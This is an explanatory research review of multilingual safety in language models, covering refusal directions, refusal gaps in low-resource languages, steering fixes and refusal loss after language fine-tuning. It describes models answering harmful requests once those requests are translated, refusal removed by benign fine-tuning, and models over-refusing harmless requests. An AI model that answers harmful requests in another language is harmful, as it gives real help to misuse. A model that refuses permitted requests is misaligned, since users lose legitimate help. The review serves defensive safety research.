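| Language (invented values) | Harmful average | Harmless average | Harmful score | Harmless score | Behaviour with a cut-off of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 2) | (1, −1) | 5.2 | 0.2 | Refuses only harmful requests |
| Language A | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 2.2 | −1.4 | Answers most harmful requests |
| Language B | (2, 0.5) | (1.5, 1) | 1.9 | 1.8 | Answers nearly everything |

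Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would completely fix the problem in Language A, but no cut-off would fix it in Language B because harmful and harmless requests get almost the same scores there. Real models don't have a single cut-off like this, but they become more likely to refuse as the score rises.

Researchers usually measure separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on where the cut-off lies, so Language A has a perfect AUC even though the model answers most harmful requests in that language.

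Registering harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that at the last token of a user's request, a model's activations for harmful requests cluster together even if it goes on to answer them. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, the activations cluster by whether the model will refuse. When the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, shifting the activations along a direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer to yes. Shifting them along a separate refusal direction could make models refuse harmless requests, but generally did not change their judgement of harm.

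### Harmful requests score lower in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for a harmfulness direction in three open models across 23 languages. Ten were high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, machine-translated from English. The table shows how often each model refused.

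| Model | Harmful, high | Harmful, medium | Harmful, low | Harmless, high | Harmless, medium | Harmless, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 9.9% |

On average, models refuse harmful requests half as often in the bottom tier as in the top tier, while their refusal of harmless requests stays low. In some cases, however, refusal barely depended on whether the request was harmful. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, and about 5% of each in Amharic.

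The team then computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23 languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in the rest, including languages in which the models rarely refused. In all three models, however, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as in the Language A example. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse more often, and refusal peaked at a larger addition in low-resource languages.

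### What 32 examples per class can repair

If the scores are merely too low, a few labelled requests in the language should be enough to find a better cut-off. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the directions of the high-resource languages and set its cut-off with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. During use, the classifier shifts the model's activations towards refusal if it labels a request harmful, and away from refusal otherwise. The model itself needs no retraining. These are averages over the three models and six low-resource languages:

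| Method | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 points |
| Classifier with high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 points |
| Classifier with 32 target-language examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 points |

For Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came without any examples in the target language, but Llama improved only with them. With high-resource examples alone, the difference between Llama's two refusal rates fell from 26.6 to 19.0 points. Adding target-language examples raised it to 41.5. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed.

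The correction closed about half of the gap with high-resource languages, and what remained had different causes in different models. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still failed to refuse, the classifier had labelled 94% harmless. For Qwen, it had labelled 68% harmful, so the method had pushed the model towards refusal without success. The clearest case is Qwen in Amharic. The classifier caught 84% of all harmful requests, but the caught requests that the model still failed to refuse made up more than half of the total. A better cut-off cannot help there, because the harm signal isn't producing a refusal.

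Poor machine translation is unlikely to account for the whole result. Aziz and colleagues also used IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Refusal rose from 6–16% to 60–89%, depending on the model. Pushing the models towards refusal on every request would have scored slightly higher, so this test shows that the direction works on locally written prompts, but it doesn't show that the method can pick out the harmful ones.

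### Requests that only look harmful

The harmless prompts in these tests were ordinary instructions that differed from the harmful ones in topic and wording, so a classifier could score well by detecting alarming words. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, replaced the harmless prompts with ones from XSTest, a public test set that includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

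A classifier was trained only on English activations and then applied to nine other languages. The AUC columns are for Qwen2.5 7B, and the last column gives the same comparison for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model.

| Language | Tier | AUC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUC, look-alike prompts | Drop | Drop in Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
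| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.173 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 | 0.365 |

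With ordinary harmless prompts, separation was nearly perfect in every language, as Aziz and colleagues' results would suggest. With look-alikes, Qwen's separation dropped by an average of 0.276 in the low-resource languages and 0.003 in English. The classifier still ranked about four in five Swahili pairs correctly, but in Amharic it did little better than guessing. For these harder distinctions, low-resource languages look more like Language B.

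Balani and Panda checked whether poor translation could explain the pattern. They translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely the results matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost identical match scores, yet the drop in Qwen was five times as large for Telugu as for Arabic, and eleven times as large as for Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, resource tier still correlated with the drop at about 0.7 in both models after they accounted for the match score.

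Tokenization is harder to rule out. Qwen's tokenizer uses about one token in Mandarin and eight in Telugu to express the content of one English word, and a higher token count could weaken the signal at the end of a request. Once the analysis included both translation quality and token counts, the correlation with tier fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was statistically significant. Token counts were not significant on their own either. They do not seem to fully explain the drop, since Hindi needs slightly more tokens than Amharic in Qwen but had a far smaller drop. Nine languages, three of them low-resource, are too few to separate the two explanations, and both models are small.

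Other features of the study may exaggerate the drop. For each type of prompt, Balani and Panda chose the layer that worked best in English, which in Qwen was layer 13 for the ordinary prompts and layer 23 for the look-alikes. If later layers are more specific to each language, some of the drop comes from the choice of layer. A classifier trained on Amharic might also find a distinction that one trained on English misses. A translation can score well overall and still contain a mistranslated word, which may be enough to turn a look-alike into a different request. The paper also describes its data inconsistently, calling the 200 harmful XSTest prompts safe requests.

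Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can be a problem in English too. Balani and Panda cite a 2026 study by Dominik Schwarz in which a difference-of-averages classifier had an AUC above 0.99 when the harmful and harmless prompts were unrelated, but 0.59 to 0.69 when they were matched in topic and form. Harmfulness directions may therefore track topic and wording more than their name suggests.

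The two sets of results are compatible if models register obvious harm in low-resource languages but are poor at finer distinctions. In that case, a cut-off chosen with ordinary harmless prompts would probably lead models to refuse many harmless requests that contain alarming words. The 12.7% refusal rate for harmless requests in Aziz and colleagues' experiment would then understate how often users are wrongly refused. Nobody appears to have tested their correction on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

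### Does one direction serve every language?

Applying a direction from a high-resource language to Swahili assumes that models represent harm similarly in both languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the strongest case for this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They computed a "refusal direction" in much the same way as Aziz and colleagues later computed a harmfulness direction, but kept only the harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse. The directions were close to parallel across 14 languages. When they added the English direction to Gemma 2 9B's activations, the share of harmful requests it answered fell to 0% in most languages.

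Yoruba was the exception, falling from 58% to 28%. It was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study, and Wang and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to languages with extremely little data.

They attributed most failures outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German, which fits the explanation. But it was 0.32 for Yoruba, higher than for German, even though Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The silhouette score is a poor guide to refusal, at least in this model.

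Measured refusal rates in Yoruba are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues' judge model classified 57% of Gemma's responses to the harmful Yoruba prompts as answers, while the judge that Aziz and colleagues used classified 67% of its responses to the same prompts as refusals. These rates can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. In a check against human labels, the second judge mislabeled answers as refusals more often than it mislabeled refusals as answers.

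Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the analysis with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5 14B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Answered with the English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
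| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English direction worked almost perfectly in Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, and partly in Bashkir and Tajik. But directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir direction was more similar to the English one at later layers, and the Tajik direction was more similar at earlier layers, so the relevant signal may be at a different depth in the models for these languages.

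Part of this asymmetry may come from the method. Computing a refusal direction requires harmful prompts that the model tends to refuse, and Qwen refused only about a tenth of the harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik. A direction based on so few clear refusals would be noisy even if the model registered harm well. Ivanova also checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native proficiency in the three languages tested. The English direction still had a substantial effect in languages where the model hardly refused, and this result is more relevant to the refusal threshold.

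*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* gives a much bleaker picture for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It measures how much of the English signal survives in another language:

```
retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%
```

Each *r* is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, not divided by its length. The retained share is 100% when two differences are identical, 0% when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1, at 27%.

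Those results conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found good separation for Swahili and Amharic in two of the same models. The choice of harmless prompts probably explains much of the conflict. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same prompts in every language. The African study took its harmless prompts for English from one dataset and those for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili from others, so the differences it compares also reflect topic and style. The same problem affects its finding that literal translations and culturally adapted prompts gave nearly identical directions, because both directions are measured from the same harmless average. The low retained shares are therefore weak evidence that the models fail to represent harm in these languages.

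Models may also differ in how separately they represent harm and language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied this with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many simpler features, only a few of them active at once. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the features that predicted harmful or safe replies pointed in similar directions to those that identified the language, especially in late layers. In Gemma 2, the two kinds of feature were largely separate. Gemma also had by far the highest refusal rate in low-resource languages in Aziz and colleagues' tests. If harm and language features overlap inside a model, switching language could shift the harmfulness score, which would explain the difference in refusal rates. This explanation is tentative because it rests on three models and the feature study covered no low-resource language.

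Miao and colleagues traced groups of connected neurons that become active when a model refuses, and compared them between English and nine other languages. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 gave unsafe answers less often in languages that shared more of these connections with English.

### From registering harm to writing a refusal

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) followed the signal further through the network, using Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. They paired harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones, a harder comparison than Aziz and colleagues made. They tested English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

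In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions were nearly the same in every language. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the signal was weaker outside English. The harmful and harmless averages were 37 units apart in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and a classifier was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

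Kompella and Mahajan separately measured the difference in activations between Sarvam's refusals and its compliant replies. This difference was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction in every layer, and it was largest at the end of the network. Sarvam divides its work among subnetworks called experts. Of the ten experts whose use best predicted harm in English, each Indian language shared five to seven in the middle of the network and at most two in the last layer. Sarvam seems to register harm in a way that its languages share, then produce the refusal through parts of the network that differ by language.

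When researchers strengthened the harm signal by adding the harmfulness direction at every step of writing a reply, Sarvam refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the harmfulness direction at a single step had no effect by the last layer, so the link between registering harm and refusing seems to build up as the model writes.

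Sarvam's developer built the model around these five languages, so they are not low-resource for it in the way that Amharic is for Qwen. Sarvam also reasons before it answers, mostly in Latin script even when the request is in an Indian language, which may strengthen its connection to English safety training. A second model, Qwen3 30B, had a similar gap, answering 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The languages also shared harm-related experts in the middle of this model's network but hardly any at the end. However, Qwen3 30B does not reason before answering, so it could not be used to test the claim that refusal builds up during writing.

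### A few examples or more text?

A cut-off in the wrong place is the easiest fault to repair. Aziz and colleagues corrected it with 64 labelled requests per language and no further pretraining text. Where this is the main fault, correcting it could lower the refusal threshold to roughly the amount of text at which a model begins to separate harmful from harmless requests. That is probably no more text than the model needs to give usable harmful answers, because both tasks require it to understand the request. The data gap would then be largely due to poor calibration, which a developer could fix soon after noticing it.

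A weak representation is harder to fix, because no cut-off can separate requests that receive the same scores. The model needs a better grasp of the language, whether from more text, a better tokenizer or transfer from a related language. Earlier work also links shared representations to safety. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that training a model in English to avoid toxic text carried over better to languages in which the model could accurately match sentences with their English translations. This suggests that refusal should improve along with general ability in a language, although the study covered only high- and medium-resource languages, and toxic text is a different problem from harmful requests.

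Until that improvement comes, a strict cut-off in Amharic would make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, while a lenient one would let harmful requests through. The data gap may therefore be short for blatant requests and longer for requests that resemble legitimate ones, such as technical questions whose answers have both harmful and ordinary uses.

Qwen often failed to refuse harmful requests in Amharic even after the classifier had identified the harm and strengthened the signal, so these failures need another remedy. Safety examples in Amharic are more likely to work. They reduced unsafe answers in Amharic to between 1% and 4% in Apertus and Llama, though not in Olmo.

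The main fault probably depends on how much training text a language has. In Swahili and Sinhala, models distinguish obviously harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, so better calibration should help. In Bashkir and Tajik, where Ivanova found hardly any separation between the two, models may need more text before calibration helps.

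## What happens to refusal when a language is added after safety training

Often one organisation trains a model to refuse harmful requests and another later trains it in Hausa. Companies such as Meta and Google release chat models that anyone can download, and universities, start-ups and national programmes train them further on languages that the original developer neglected. For a language with as little text as Swahili, this works much better than training a model from scratch. But the language is then added after the original safety training, which may have included no examples in that language.

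### How later training can open a gap

Some teams start from a base model, continue its pretraining in the new language, and then do their own instruction and safety training. The Hindi model in *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024) was made this way. Its developers lacked good Hindi instruction data, so they fine-tuned it on about 200,000 English examples. After pretraining, they used Hindi only in the preference training, which had about 60,000 translated examples alongside 200,000 English ones. Such a model inherits no refusals from the original company's chat model, so its safety depends on the new team's data.

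Other teams add a language such as Igbo to a finished chat model. As the model's ability in that language rises, it may continue to refuse harmful requests in English but not in the new language. Its refusal may also weaken, because training on text in the new language changes parameters that refusal depends on. If every example in the new training teaches the model to answer, the training may overwrite refusal.

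Users can become less safe even if a model's refusal rate stays the same. Suppose that, of the harmful requests in a language, a model could usefully answer 10% (*C*) and refuses 20% (*R*). It then gives usable harmful answers to *C* × (1 − *R*), or 8%, of those requests. If later training raises *C* to 60% and leaves *R* at 20%, the share rises to 48%. Refusal would have to reach about 87% to bring it back to 8%.

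### What plain text does to English refusal

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining two finished Olmo 2 chat models on Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo, using 200 million tokens of each. The average score on a set of English safety tests fell from 85.1 to 79.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 82.1 to 73.7 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The lowest score was 65.7, for the larger model after training on Hausa.

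The team then tried to prevent this loss. They ran 500 English instruction examples through the model to find which half of the parameters in each layer contributed most to its existing abilities, froze that half, and trained the rest. They repeated the experiment for Igbo with a tenth of the text. The table gives the smaller model's English safety score and its accuracy on four-option Igbo reading questions, where guessing would score 25%.

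| Igbo text added | English safety, ordinary training | Igbo reading, ordinary training | English safety, half frozen | Igbo reading, half frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 30.1% | 85.1 | 30.1% |
| 20 million tokens | 83.5 | 34.1% | 84.8 | 35.7% |
| 200 million tokens | 81.6 | 39.6% | 85.1 | 40.1% |

With ordinary training, Igbo ability rose and English safety fell as the amount of text grew. Freezing prevented the safety decline without slowing gains in Igbo. It worked nearly as well in the larger model, where the average safety score fell by 1.6 points.

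Ordinary training damaged much besides safety. After 200 million tokens of Igbo, the smaller model's score for following precise English instructions dropped from 67.5% to 36.9%. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute such losses partly to training on plain text, which lacks the markers that separate a user's request from the model's reply. They tested safety only in English, so their results don't show whether the model refused harmful requests in Igbo, with or without freezing.

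### A thousand harmless examples

Much less training can also disturb refusal. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless English prompt-response pairs with the help of an AI model and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each language separately, repeating every run with three random seeds. They then measured how often each model answered 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its fine-tuning. These are results for the smallest model in each family:

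| Model | Fine-tuning language | Harmful requests answered in English | Harmful requests answered in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
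| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma answered far more harmful requests after fine-tuning in any language except Irish, and the rate often doubled. It answered harmless requests about as often as before, so the fine-tuning had not simply made it more likely to answer any request. Qwen answered fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but also fewer harmless ones, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training had damaged the model.

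The training settings were aggressive, but even with the update scaled down to a quarter of its strength, Gemma answered 37% to 45% of harmful English requests, more than it did before the update.

Testing only in English would have missed some of the damage in larger models. After fine-tuning in languages other than English, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma generally answered harmful requests less often in English, but it answered them much more often in the fine-tuning language, and in Portuguese the rate quadrupled. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B answered harmful requests more often in English after every run, but more often in the fine-tuning language for only half of the languages. In a smaller check, Llama 3.1 8B also answered harmful requests more often in English after fine-tuning in either English or Hindi.

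In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama models, harmful answers rose more in languages with more online text, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. Neither correlation would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the twelve the team tested. The pattern would make sense if the models wrote Irish and Tagalog too badly to give harmful answers in them, but the training data may also be responsible, since reviewers found 17% of the sampled Irish translations inaccurate.

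The models already supported all nine languages, and 1,000 examples are far too few to teach a new one. The study therefore shows that refusal in small models can be fragile enough to change without a large gain in language ability.

### A language the model did not know

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) came closer to adding a language the model did not already know. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3 chat model on 52,000 harmless instructions in Newari, a language of Nepal with very little available text, and ran similar experiments with two artificial languages. The Newari model gave unsafe answers to 32 of 100 harmful requests in English and 44 of 100 in Newari. Across all the Llama models, the counts ranged from 28 to 44 in English and from 44 to 67 in the new languages.

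The paper gives no English count for Llama before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it how much English refusal the training removed. The comparison between languages is more informative. After an OpenAI model learned a new language from 4,000 harmless examples, it gave unsafe answers to 7% of requests in English and 31% in the new language. Its refusal mostly worked in English but was weaker in the new language.

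Translated sentence pairs, which developers often use to connect a new language to English, did not reduce unsafe answers. When Upadhayay and Behzadan included them in the Newari training, unsafe answers rose from 32 to 44 in English and from 44 to 49 in Newari. The Newari increase was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the pairs had transferred refusal from English to Newari.

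In the last layers of the Llama models, English words kept a higher probability in safe replies than in unsafe ones. This fits the evidence from Sarvam-30B that models use different parts to write refusals in different languages. But *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong et al., 2024) found that harmful fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusal in many others, which suggests that languages share much of the refusal mechanism. The two findings are compatible if languages share the part that recognizes harm but each needs its own route from recognition to refusal. A newly added language could then lack that route, and careless training in it could still damage refusal in the others.

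### Regional models beside the originals

Published safety results for regional models rarely compare the same model before and after adaptation. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) provides a rough substitute by testing regional and general chat models on the same 500 prompts in formal Indonesian. Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model built from Qwen2.5, gave unsafe answers to 40.2%, compared with 15.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. SahabatAI, an Indonesian model based on Gemma 2, gave unsafe answers to 13.6%, compared with 4.4% for Google's chat version of Gemma 2. SahabatAI's rate was higher in Javanese (26.6%) and Sundanese (34.8%), but the team did not test Gemma in those languages.

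These comparisons mix the effect of the added language with differences in each developer's instruction and safety training. The prompts also cover misinformation and religious or cultural offence, so an unsafe answer is often not the kind of harmful help that refusal tests measure. Regional models are not always less safe. SeaLLMs v3, another Southeast Asian model, had an unsafe rate of 7.2% in formal Indonesian, the lowest of any open model tested except Gemma. The result for SEA-LION v3 is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama and in another as a 9-billion-parameter model. Its unsafe rate of 11.0% would be an improvement on Llama's 19.8%, but the 9-billion version is based on Gemma, which had a lower unsafe rate than 11.0%.

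*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), from the national research programme AI Singapore, gives a more direct comparison. AI Singapore continued pretraining NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 base models on Southeast Asian languages, then gave them new instruction training. The continued pretraining used 150 billion tokens for the 30-billion-parameter model and 33.5 billion for the 120-billion-parameter model. The description of the data lists instructions, reasoning, code and translations, but has no separate safety category. The table compares NVIDIA's chat models with the adapted versions, on a scale where 0 is random guessing.

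| Language | Understanding, 30B | Safety, 30B | Understanding, 120B | Safety, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 43.5 | 0 → 10.2 |
| Tamil | 19.4 → 75.3 | 0 → 0 | 17.9 → 80.0 | 0 → 65.6 |
| Malay | 52.6 → 64.4 | 27.3 → 24.6 | 55.2 → 68.7 | 21.4 → 34.7 |
| Filipino | 58.3 → 62.8 | 32.8 → 37.9 | 68.4 → 65.7 | 45.2 → 41.9 |
| Thai | 57.0 → 56.3 | 56.7 → 45.8 | 56.5 → 57.9 | 30.4 → 32.3 |
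| Vietnamese | 66.8 → 64.0 | 40.5 → 48.8 | 63.5 → 65.9 | 47.4 → 47.5 |
| Indonesian | 70.5 → 66.5 | 54.4 → 46.1 | 63.4 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 49.3 |

The safety score comes from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests whether a model can identify unsafe text, not whether it refuses harmful requests. The clearest sign of a gap is in Tamil, where the smaller model's general understanding rose from 19 to 75 while its recognition of unsafe text stayed at zero. That zero could also mean that the model failed to answer in the required format. In the larger model, both scores rose. Safety scores for Indonesian, which both original models already handled fairly well, fell by 6 to 8 points at both sizes.

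### Putting refusal back

Azmi and colleagues repaired Sailor2's safety using 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, each paired with a safe reply from GPT-4o. The last column below covers only prompts about malicious uses, such as illegal activities and disinformation, which are the most similar to those in ordinary refusal tests. The percentages in that column are calculated from the paper's counts.

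| Test language | All unsafe answers | Unsafe answers on malicious uses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2% → 7.0% | 31% → 1% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8% → 5.8% | 21% → 0% |
| Javanese | 39.2% → 9.0% | 36% → 3% |
| Sundanese | 35.6% → 9.0% | 26% → 2% |

Refusal carried over to Javanese and Sundanese without safety examples in either, though both languages are related to Indonesian and Sailor2 already supported them. Scores on six Indonesian ability tests changed by less than one point. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, which probably makes the result look better than it is, and the team did not measure over-refusal. Still, about 2,000 examples removed most of the unsafe answers. Krasnodębska and colleagues similarly restored refusal in a Llama model that had lost it.

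The same approach worked less well in a language the model barely knew. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on Hausa safety examples. Before this training, a judge model rated all 500 of its replies to harmful Hausa prompts as safe, but 96% of them as low-quality Hausa. The safety rate stayed at 100% in every version, so any effect of the training can appear only in the other measures. Helpfulness and refusal quality are scored from 0 to 1.

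| Version | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 corrected translations | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned on those plus 7,000 uncorrected ones | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 3,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning made the refusals more fluent, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO then taught the model more precisely when to refuse but made it less fluent. But the DPO versions score so close to the original on every measure that DPO may just have undone the fine-tuning. A model with such weak Hausa probably needs more ordinary Hausa text before safety examples can help much, and that text would also bring it closer to harmful capability.

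The original developer could make refusal harder to remove through later training by including safety material in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning on mathematics nearly quadrupled the unsafe answer rate of conventionally trained models, but barely raised it in models whose pretraining had included safety material. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), one model received 500 million tokens of safety text at the end of pretraining, while a matching model received ordinary web text. After the same instruction and preference training, the first refused 69.1% of harmful requests and the second 59.0%, with almost no difference in how often they refused harmless ones. Neither experiment added a language, so it remains unknown whether this kind of refusal would survive training on 200 million tokens of Igbo, or extend to requests in Igbo.

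## How large the gap is in current models

Recent estimates of the refusal gap range from negative values, where a model is safer outside English, to a case where a model gave unsafe answers to 44% of the requests it handled safely in English. Lemofouet and colleagues write in their review that earlier work consistently found greater risk in low-resource languages. The averages in the 2026 tests mostly agree, but some of the tested models have almost no gap and others do worst in English.

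Three of these tests are especially large. Neuwinger and colleagues compared eight open models in 60 languages, separately from their training experiments. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in ten languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely deployed models in 79 languages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same tests as Migone's paper, and the table takes the details of translation and judging from the Welo Data report.

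| Study | Models | Languages besides English | Who translated | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuwinger and colleagues | 8 open models | 59 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | Average unsafe rate in translation from 0.4% to 13.7%, depending on the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | 9 | Native speakers | GPT-5.2 | 22 configurations least safe in English |
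| Migone | 10 widely deployed models | 78 | Commercial translation software | Automated grader | 21.9% to 44.4% of prompts handled safely in English fail in translation |

### Eight open models in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues gave each model about 174,000 harmful prompts built from the 200 HarmBench requests and nearly 30,000 harmless prompts built from the same templates. The English column below also uses filled templates, so it is the fairest comparison with the translations. The original HarmBench wording gives some models a different baseline. For example, Llama's English rate is 13.0% on the original requests and 8.0% on the templates.

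| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, translated | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 33.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
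| Apertus 70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 4.6% |

Qwen3.5 has almost no gap on this test and refuses few harmless requests. GPT-OSS is about as safe, but it refuses nearly a third of harmless requests, which makes its safety less impressive.

Olmo has the largest gap. Testing it only in English would have made it look almost perfectly safe. Olmo and both of the older Apertus models also refuse fewer harmless requests outside English, so they seem to refuse all kinds of requests less often in other languages.

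Llama has the opposite pattern. In English it refuses almost no harmless requests and answers 8.0% of harmful ones, while in Dutch it refuses 27.8% of harmless requests and answers 0.4% of harmful ones. This resembles the misplaced cut-off from the activation studies, except that Llama's is stricter outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports a similar case in one of its two models, which refused harmful requests about equally often in every language but refused 6.4% of harmless ones in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in 11 other languages.

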